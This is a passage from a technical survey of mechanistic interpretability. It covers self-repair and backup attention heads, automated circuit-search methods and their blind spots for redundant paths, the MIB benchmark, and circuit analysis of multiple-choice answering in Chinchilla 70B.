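| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models did slightly better after losing these heads (a negative fall means a rise), while the three larger ones lost more than half of what was removed. This is partly because the larger models have less suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model.

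The backups respond in the 12B model too. Freezing them made the fall 0.30 larger, even though the net contribution of all the responding heads had risen by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' responses may cancel others', but have not tested this. The repair is also spread across more heads in the 12B model, where 34 were needed to account for 90% of the helpful response, compared with one in the 1B model.

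If larger models repair less, ablating a primary head measures its importance more accurately. But a circuit would need many more heads if it had to include the backups to be complete. The evidence comes from one task, and the largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger models.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find the Backup Name Movers, Wang and colleagues removed the Name Movers and searched the damaged model again. Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), a method from July 2026, turns this into a routine. It starts with a set of primary heads that the researcher supplies, and measures each remaining head twice:

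1. how much ablating the head changes the output of the intact model;
2. how much ablating it changes the output once the primary heads are gone.

A head's score is the drop from ablating it after the primary is removed, minus the drop from ablating it in the intact model. In the three-node example, take B1 as the primary. Ablating B2 causes no drop in the intact model and a drop of 0.5 once B1 is removed, so B2 scores 0.5. Ablating A causes a drop of 0.5 in both cases, so A scores 0. Measuring only with B1 removed would not distinguish B2 from A, because both drops are 0.5.

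CoAx's developers prove that no method can identify a perfectly dormant backup from measurements of individual components in the intact model. Their proof uses a model whose logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is the contribution that produces the behaviour, b is the backup's activation, and q is 1 when the primary component works and 0 when it has been removed. When q is 1, b is multiplied by zero, so ablating the backup or slightly changing its activation has no effect, just as for a component unrelated to the task. When q is 0, the whole contribution depends on b.

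CoAx was tested on GPT-2 small, the only model with a documented list of backups. Given the three Name Movers, it ranked the other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941 (a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, where chance is 50%). On average, the top eight places held four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 held about six. CoAx's second measurement alone reached 0.758. Among methods that estimate each head's influence on the output of the intact model, the best reached 0.815, which would not be possible if the backups had no influence in that model. Two other signals from the intact model identified the backups about as well as CoAx did. A ranking based on which heads are active together reached 0.93, and one based on how strongly heads attend to the right name reached 0.96.

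The developers then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups. They measured incompleteness by comparing how much performance the model and the circuit each lose when the Name Movers are removed. Any gap between the two that existed before the removal cancels out, which avoids one of Niels and Iván's objections to the original score. But the measure covers only this one removal, out of the millions in Wang and colleagues' definition. The developers' main result is that incompleteness fell from 0.75 to 0.21.

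Their more detailed comparison gives a smaller fall, from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads chosen by the second measurement alone did even better in that comparison, scoring 0.18, although ranking heads this way was much worse at identifying backups. A low score on this test therefore does not show that the right heads have been added.

Freezing heads at their normal outputs gives more direct evidence. With the Name Movers removed, freezing CoAx's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random heads by 0.27, with wide variation. The larger drop for CoAx's selection suggests that some heads outside Wang and colleagues' list also help compensate for the missing Name Movers.

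CoAx's results were weaker in eight other models, which had up to 8 billion parameters. These models have no documented backups, so the developers used a different task, continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. They took the four most important induction heads as the primary set and removed ten more heads that CoAx had selected. This did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but less than removing the next ten induction heads in three of them. Averaged over model families, a gradient-based method that used only the intact model did slightly better than CoAx, although CoAx had beaten such methods in GPT-2 small.

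CoAx also needs a primary set to start from. The set can be incomplete, since a single Name Mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but it must be the right kind. When the developers supplied other components whose removal had a similar effect on the output, the score dropped to 0.40, worse than chance. If self-repair has hidden the primary components from the original search, there is no primary set to give CoAx. A single pass also misses any backups that act only after the first backups are removed. A researcher could add the first backups to the primary set and repeat the search, but would not know how many rounds were enough.

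### Whether a complete circuit needs its backups

Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a complete circuit must include every backup, so in the three-node example, a circuit of A and B1 is incomplete without B2. Niels and Iván call this a debatable design decision.

The argument against including dormant backups in a circuit is that they are artefacts of the experiment. A model in normal use never loses its Name Movers, and ablation can produce internal states that no input would. Rushing and Nanda warn that models were never trained to respond sensibly to such states, so what looks like repair may be an accident. They had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but found that part of it was a LayerNorm effect, caused by the way ablation changed the size of the residual stream. On this view, a circuit should explain how the model reaches its answer, so it should leave out heads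 that contributed nothing to that answer.

The argument for including backup components in a circuit is that people want circuits partly to predict what happens when they change a model, for instance by disabling the Name Movers. Primary components can also be damaged outside experiments. Companies often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, and Gupta and colleagues simulated this for ten important heads in Pythia-410M, using a deliberately crude method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54. Anyone relying on a circuit that left out the compensating components would have predicted a much larger drop.

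Both arguments assume that backups are inactive until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Ablation only compares a neuron's normal output with one replacement, so they varied the strength of its signal in steps. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal from the opposite statement. A component that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise. Most of the components they examined instead followed a nearly straight line:

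contribution = own + γ × λ

"Own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 it was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. In their view, counterweights already oppose the signal before ablation, rather than lying dormant until ablation activates them. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fit the linear relationship, all as counterweights.

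This is good evidence against a sharp switch in those components, but it doesn't rule one out everywhere. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not fit the line.

CoAx also found that the Backup Name Movers are active in the intact model, where they directly add 0.57 to the logit difference. This rises to 1.68 when the Name Movers are removed. In the intact model, ablating all eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30, ablating the three Name Movers lowers it by 0.28, and ablating both groups lowers it by 1.30. The two groups matter about equally when each is ablated alone, so it would be hard to justify a circuit that included the Name Movers but left out the backups.

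The dispute is then only about components that really are inactive in the intact model. They can be left out of an explanation of how a model produced a particular answer, but they are needed to predict what the model will do after someone edits or compresses it.

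## Automated circuit search and redundant paths

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, one class of heads at a time, which becomes less practical as models grow. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has nearly 3.9 million. Since 2023, researchers have developed three families of search algorithm to automate the tracing. The first removes edges one at a time, the second estimates every edge's effect from gradients, and the third learns which edges to keep. All three can easily miss redundant paths because they usually look for a small subgraph that behaves like the whole model when run alone.

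### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a greedy search that works backwards from the output as Wang and colleagues did:

1. Start with the whole model and visit its nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
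3. Compare the new predictions with the intact model's, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The surviving edges form the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

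ACDC was less successful at finding components that make the right answer less likely. On indirect object identification, it missed the Negative Name Movers with logit difference as the metric, and found them only at very low thresholds with KL divergence. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges, as its developers noticed in one experiment.

ACDC tries each edge once, which takes about one run of the model per edge for every prompt. The number of runs therefore grows in proportion to the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write that it grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but this seems to be a mistake. ACDC is still too slow for a model with millions of edges, where each run also takes more compute.

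### Estimating effects from gradients

Syed and colleagues avoided the separate runs with edge attribution patching (EAP). It relies on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an internal value changes slightly:

estimated effect of an edge = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient at the clean value

EAP needs one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all the edges. It needs only these three passes regardless of the number of edges, which is why gradient methods became popular for larger models. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects and keeps as many as desired.

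EAP recovered manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of each edge's effect were rough. For a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with the effects they measured by patching each edge. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and they concluded that EAP overestimates the effects by about a factor of two. They suggested using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

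Edge attribution patching (EAP) relies on gradients, which describe only small changes. If corrupting an edge slightly has no effect, but corrupting it fully breaks the answer, EAP gives that edge a score near zero. EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric at all, because KL divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, where all its gradients are zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They feed the model several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs and average the gradients:

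estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × average gradient over the blends

With five blends, EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. When GPT-2 small had to choose a verb to match a noun, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued the essential edge from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On indirect object identification, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 80%.

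Adding up scores across positions can also hide edges. Most gradient searches give each edge one score for the whole sentence, so an edge that scores +100 at one word and −100 at another gets a total of zero. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges twice, once allowing scores to cancel across positions and once not. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data. Their version of EAP scores each position separately.

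Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their circuits were complete, so they kept edges with large negative scores. But they found that Wang and colleagues' test required too much computation, and it was unclear how to choose sensible sets of components to remove.

### Learning a mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1, called a mask:

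what the edge carries = z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence from the intact model low while reducing the number of edges towards a target. Each mask is then rounded to 0 or 1, and the edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit. Unlike EAP, this method accounts for how edges work in combination, because every training step runs the model with many edges partly or fully corrupted.

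Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, but the number of steps does not have to grow with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU and keeping about 3.4% of the edges. Lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | Passes through the model | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence, 200 prompts | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts |
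|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward per edge | 5.2 hours | too slow | 0.92 | – |
| EAP | two forward, one backward | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | forward and backward at every training step | 46 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, because Edge Pruning trains on the same measure that the table reports. Edge Pruning also needs more memory than the other methods, because each node must be able to receive its own mixture of all earlier outputs.

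Bhaskar and colleagues scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B by splitting the memory it requires across 32 H100 GPUs. They searched for two circuits that evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", one for prompts with only an instruction and one for prompts that also contained three worked examples.

The instruction circuit has 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges and was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for prompts with examples has 1,464 edges and was right 87.25% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits share 653 edges, and those edges alone were right 72.5% of the time on instruction prompts and 68.25% on prompts with examples.

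Compression to less than 0.04% of the edges is impressive, but these scores all come from running circuits alone, so they cannot show whether CodeLlama has other ways of evaluating the same expressions. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent which computations the full model needs.

### What the MIB benchmark measures

Each of these methods looked best in the paper that introduced it, on the tasks and scores that paper chose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

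MIB tests a method at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. At each size it calculates

f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (model's score − score with everything ablated)

where the score is a logit difference. The circuit matches the model when f is 1. The benchmark then summarises the curve of f against circuit size in two ways. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

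*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the latest full set of results. The table gives some of the CMD scores, with a few baselines from Mueller and colleagues. IOI stands for indirect object identification, and a dash means no result.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
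|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Average of gradient scores and Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| EAP-IG without edges of unstable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
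| Whole paths (IPE) | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

Several methods are nearly perfect on indirect object identification, but science questions remain harder. No method is best in every case, and plain EAP is competitive on Llama despite its poor KL divergence in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested RelP, a gradient method that treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed during the backward pass. Against the original baselines on Llama-3.1 8B, it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two.

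*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. In GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It worked less well on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers and therefore far more possible paths. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search examined too few of them.

Neither MIB score tests completeness, because neither involves removing the circuit from the model. If two identical paths are joined by an OR, a method that ranks all of path 1 first reaches f = 1 once that path is included, and f stays at 1 whether the method ranks path 2 next or last. A method that alternates between the paths reaches f = 1 later and gets a worse score.

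A high CPR can even be a sign that a circuit is missing components. The best CPR for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is 2.43, so on average the circuits favour the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out heads that lower the right name's logit. Mueller and colleagues intended CMD for researchers who want those heads too. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for finding those heads, because including them lowers f.

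The closest thing to a completeness test in MIB uses a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench. This lets them check whether a method ranks the circuit's edges above the others. EAP-IG's best variant has a ROC-AUC of 0.81 on this test, where 0.5 is chance. Actually patching each edge scored only 0.28, possibly because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it, or because the effect of removing one edge poorly predicts the effect of removing many. The test does penalize a method for missing an edge, but it covers only one artificial model, and it can show whether a method finds redundant paths only if that model contains some. The new methods in the shared task have no score on it.

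### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues worked out which parts of a circuit the three families should miss. They treat a node and its inputs as a logic gate. An AND gate works only if all its inputs do, an OR gate works if at least one does, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs' separate contributions.

Each gate has its own one-layer transformer, built with two heads, A1 and A2, that feed an output. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1. In the ADDER version, the heads output 1 and 1.5. Corrupting a head sets its output to 0.

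| Gate | Both clean | After noising A1 | Both corrupted | After denoising A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses A1 in the OR gate, as in the earlier example of two interchangeable heads. Denoising misses A1 in the AND gate, because restoring one head has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Either method alone finds the inputs of an ADDER gate.

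ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all normally use noising, but they handle an OR gate with inputs A1 and A2 differently. If ACDC corrupts A1 first, the output doesn't change, so it leaves A1 corrupted. Corrupting A2 then drops the output to 0, so ACDC keeps A2. If it tested A2 first, it would keep A1 instead. Edge Pruning also keeps only one of the two, depending on the masks' starting values. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it finds neither.

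When two inputs are interchangeable, a circuit that keeps either one is equally faithful. This partly explains why the search order matters in ACDC, and why repeated searches can return different circuits that work equally well.

Pressure for small circuits deletes redundant paths. In Edge Pruning, the second input to an OR gate does not reduce the KL divergence but adds to the edge count, so the training objective favours removing it. A perfect search for the smallest faithful circuit would also remove it, so more thorough optimisation would not help.

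Newer methods may also tend to leave out redundant paths, even if they don't use ablation. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record a model's activations during ordinary runs and use regression to predict later components' activations from earlier ones. They report accuracy similar to EAP-IG's on InterpBench with a fraction of the computation. But they use the lasso, a form of regression that penalises every connection, and when two inputs carry nearly the same signal, the lasso tends to keep just one.

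### Why the removal test can pass with parts missing

Chen and colleagues measure completeness with the removal test, which has a weakness of its own. They illustrate it with a model in which an AND gate and an OR gate feed an ADDER:

C = (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4)

With all four inputs working, C is 2.

| Inputs in the circuit | C when the circuit runs alone | C after removing the circuit from the model |
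|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 |

The second circuit is the smallest that is perfectly faithful. It needs both inputs of the AND gate but only one of the OR gate's. When we remove this circuit, the OR gate still works because A4, an input the circuit leaves out, remains active.

The third circuit is the smallest that passes the removal test. It must include both inputs of the OR gate, since either one left in the model would keep that gate working. But removing A1 is enough to disable the AND gate, so the circuit can leave A2 out. It passes perfectly even though it lacks a component the model needs, and when run alone it produces only half the output.

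In general, according to Chen and colleagues, the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates and one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test perfectly contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates and one input to each AND gate. A researcher who wanted a small circuit and used only faithfulness or only the removal test would therefore miss some components, though different ones in each case.

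### Searching in both directions

Since noising and denoising miss different inputs, Chen and colleagues combine them. They adapted each method slightly differently:

- ACDC adds together an edge's effects under noising and denoising, and removes the edge if the total is below the threshold.
- EAP adds the estimates from gradients in the clean run and in the corrupted run.
- Edge Pruning learns one set of masks for each direction and averages them. Training a single set for both goals could make the gradients interfere with each other.

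This adds a second set of measurements for each edge but does not require testing combinations of edges, so the computation required should roughly double at most.

Comparing the two searches also labels each edge by gate type. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, it will contain many ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these will be mislabeled as AND edges.

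Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small with three tasks: indirect object identification, completing a range of years, and choosing a pronoun such as "themselves" to match its noun. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits harmed performance more than removing those found by noising alone, as measured by KL divergence and accuracy. The gap was widest for EAP, as expected, because in theory EAP with noising should find no OR inputs.

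For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits when run alone, and for EAP they were more faithful. Circuits found with only denoising were clearly worse.

The combined circuits also varied less between searches. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For indirect object identification with 5,000 edges, adding denoising reduced the average disagreement by about 510 edges for Edge Pruning, 127 for ACDC and 15 for EAP. This fits the idea that an arbitrary choice between OR inputs causes some of the variation. But the published figures give only the reductions, not how much variation remained.

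The labels were checked by removing one or two edges from the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more than removing one. These results match the definitions, but the check covered only circuits for indirect object identification.

The labels also matched the roles that Wang and colleagues gave the heads. AND gates mostly combined heads from different classes, while the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from the same class. OR edges individually contributed least to the output, so methods that rank edges by their separate effects tend to drop them.

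Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical and find it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage, since the combined circuits are usually no more faithful than the old ones. This assessment seems too modest given the removal results, which show that noising missed edges that mattered. Still, all of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small.

### When a redundant path has two parts

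The theory assumes that the node a gate feeds has a direct connection to the output. Chen and colleagues make this assumption to keep the analysis simple, and add that further gates in between would make each gate's effect hard to isolate. An ADDER in between does no harm, as in their example with C, because it passes every change on. Other gates can block the change. Consider

B = (A1 AND A2) OR (A3 AND A4)

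This is the earlier toy model of two redundant paths, each of which needs both its heads. Changing A1 alone has no effect on B in either direction:

- *Noising.* All four inputs start clean and B is 1. Corrupting A1 breaks the first path, but the second still works, so B stays at 1.
- *Denoising.* All four start corrupted and B is 0. Restoring A1 doesn't repair the first path, because A2 is still corrupted, so B stays at 0.

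The same is true of A2, A3 and A4. Testing each input separately, in either direction, would suggest that none of them matters. EAP would give all four a score of zero, even if the noising and denoising scores were added together.

The combined version of ACDC does better, but still misses whichever input it tests first. If that is A1, it has no effect in either direction, so ACDC removes it. A1 is then clean in the denoising run, so A2 has an effect there. In the noising run, removing A1 has broken the first path, so A3 and A4 have an effect. ACDC therefore keeps A2, A3 and A4.

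Edge Pruning has the same limit if the pressure for a small circuit is strong. The smallest set of inputs that can produce B on its own is one whole path, such as A1 and A2. The smallest set that stops B when corrupted is one input from each path, such as A1 and A3. Together, the two sets always cover three of the four inputs.

Any three of these inputs, like the three heads in the earlier example, pass the faithfulness and removal tests but do badly on the incompleteness score.

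The labels would also be wrong. If ACDC tried the inputs in order, a noising search would find A3 and A4, and a separate denoising search would find A2 and A4. A3 would then be labeled an AND input, A2 an OR input and A4 an ADDER input, although all four inputs do the same kind of job.

This arrangement, an OR of ANDs, is probably not rare. In Chen and colleagues' own map of GPT-2 small, an Induction Head needs input from both Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads, and several Induction Heads feed the same S-Inhibition Head through an OR gate. Real heads are seldom fully on or off, so a small effect may still get through, and a search with a low enough threshold might detect it.

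Testing inputs in pairs would find all four. Corrupting A1 and A3 together stops B, and restoring A1 and A2 together brings it back. But GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and CodeLlama-13B has about 7.5 trillion. Longer paths or additional backups would require testing larger groups, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

In principle, EAP-IG can detect this pattern with less computation. Chen and colleagues used plain EAP to represent gradient methods, but EAP-IG raises all the inputs together, so it also tests states between fully corrupted and fully clean. In their toy transformers, an AND gate outputs max(0, x − 1) and an OR gate outputs min(1, x), where x is the sum of the inputs. If we build B from these gates and raise all four inputs together from 0 to 1, B starts to rise when they reach 0.5 and levels off at 0.75. Between those points, a small change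 in any one input changes B by the same amount.

With five blends, the inputs take the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only 0.6 falls in the sensitive range, so each input gets an estimated effect of 0.2 in size, while an irrelevant input gets 0. EAP-IG would detect all four. But if a gate switched more sharply, its sensitive range could fall between two blends, and EAP-IG would miss it. An input of the same strength that simply added to the output would score 1, so a researcher who kept only the highest-scoring edges might discard both paths.

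## Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla 70B

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on GPT-2 small, which has about 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues ran an early test of whether these methods scale in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), using Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model about 600 times as large. They found a small group of components that produce the answer to a multiple-choice question. This group is only the last part of a circuit, and their explanation of how its main heads work proved partly wrong.

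### A task the smaller models could not do

The questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 exam questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Each prompt contains a question and four answers labelled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to work out which answer is right and then find its letter, and Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step.

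They could not start from a circuit in a smaller Chinchilla model because the smaller models failed at this step. The table shows accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Scored on the letter | Scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had the knowledge to answer some of the questions but couldn't convert its answers into letters. To confirm this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to "concent" when one of them is "concent". Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they predicted that a letter should come next but not which one.

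Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the cause was a lack of multiple-choice questions in the training data rather than the inherent difficulty of the task. Results from later models support this. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters could match answers to letters. Olmo 7B learned to do so partway through training, between steps 80,000 and 100,000. A researcher starting today could therefore study the task in a much smaller model first.

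### Ranking components by direct effect

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. If each neuron counts as a separate node at each position in the text, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion nodes, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for each node.

Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of these runs by starting with direct effects. Because the components' outputs add up in the residual stream, a single run gives every component's direct effect on the logits, as long as the final scaling factor stays fixed. They scored each component by

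net direct effect = its contribution to the right letter − its average contribution to A, B, C and D

For example, a head that adds 1.0 to the correct letter's logit and 0.2 to each of the other three has an average contribution of 0.4 and a net direct effect of 0.6.

They averaged the scores over 128 prompts from six subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well. A few components had fairly large effects, and many had small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of the model's total, made up 80% of the summed positive direct effect.

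To check these 45 nodes, Lieberum and colleagues took pairs of questions whose correct answers had different letters. They ran the model on the first question but replaced the outputs of the 45 nodes with those from the second. If the nodes carry the answer, the model should give the second question's letter. It usually did, and with these replacements it recovered most of its normal accuracy.

### The Correct Letter heads

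The 32 heads fall roughly into four groups, though the boundaries are not sharp:

- *Correct Letter heads* attend from the final token to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit.
- *Single Letter heads* attend mostly to one particular letter, whichever answer is right.
- *Uniform heads* attend about equally to all four letters.
- *Amplification heads* attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

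Most of the 13 MLPs are also specialised. They help strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, and have little effect or even do harm when the other letters are correct.

The Correct Letter heads interested Lieberum and colleagues most, because they could implement a general method for finding the right letter. One of them, head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), had the largest direct effect in the model. These heads attend to the letters and not to the text of the answers. But each letter comes before its answer, and a transformer cannot pass information backwards, so the token "B" holds nothing about the text of answer B. The heads must find out which letter to attend to in some other way. (Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku later failed to explain this step on a similar question.)

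For each Correct Letter head, Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries at the final token and the keys at the four letters. They subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys, and found that only the remaining differences indicated which letter was correct. The three directions in which these differences varied most captured 65–80% of the variation, and the heads worked as well as before when the researchers discarded everything else in the queries and keys.

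In L40 H62, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner of the correct letter. The heads needed almost nothing beyond three dimensions to choose among the letters. This is more informative than the fact that three dimensions were enough, since any four points fit in a three-dimensional space.

### What the 45 nodes leave out

The long tail contains the other 20% of the positive direct effect, spread over thousands of components. The patching test does not show that this share is unimportant. Suppose the positive effects add up to 10, with 8 from the 45 nodes and 2 from the tail. In the patched run, the 45 nodes contribute 8 to the new letter and the tail contributes 2 to the old one, so the new letter wins. But if we replaced the 45 nodes' outputs with averages, so that they no longer contributed to any particular letter, the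 tail's 2 might be enough to produce the right answer. Finding out would require a removal test of this kind, but Lieberum and colleagues tested the nodes only by inserting activations from another question.

The 80% figure also excludes components with consistently negative direct effects. Leaving out such components can make a circuit look better than it is, as with the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem.

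Other components are missing because of how the score works. A head that adds 1.0 to all four letters has a net direct effect of zero, even though it may be the reason the model answers with a letter at all. Lieberum and colleagues found several such components but did not pursue them, because they wanted to know how the model chooses between the letters.

Ranking by direct effect also excludes everything that happens before the final token. The model computes the logits only from the residual stream at that token, so a component acting at an earlier token has a direct effect of zero, however important it is.

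Direct effects can be misleading. Head L24 H18 had a small direct effect, but its total effect stood out sharply from those of its neighbours in the ranking. Using path patching, Lieberum and colleagues found that it attends to the end of the right answer's text and passes the Correct Letter heads information about where to attend. They called such heads content gatherers. L24 H18 had just enough direct effect to be among the 45 heads, but two other content gatherers, L19 H51 and L26 H20, apparently did not. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post about Llama 3 models, acknowledges the same weakness in its own list of heads, which it also ranked by direct effect.

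Total effects were not a reliable check on the ranking. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not explain. Almost all 45 nodes also had a negative total effect when the right answer was B. The researchers suspected that backup behaviour was distorting the results, and did not use total effects to remove nodes from the list. The list may therefore include nodes whose contributions later components cancel.

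Cancellation can also cause a search to miss nodes. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If a gradient method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it will put the total at 0.01. Kramár and colleagues found that errors like this caused their gradient method to overlook important nodes. They reduced the problem by repeating the calculation while blocking one layer's gradients at a time, which disrupts the cancellation.

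### The earlier part of the circuit

Lieberum and colleagues made only a preliminary study of the components that feed the Correct Letter heads. Besides the content gatherers, they found many MLPs, mostly after layer 15, that act on the letter tokens. These MLPs strengthen the information about which letter each token is, so that a Correct Letter head attending to "B" raises the logit of "B". Their contributions differed between Correct Letter heads.

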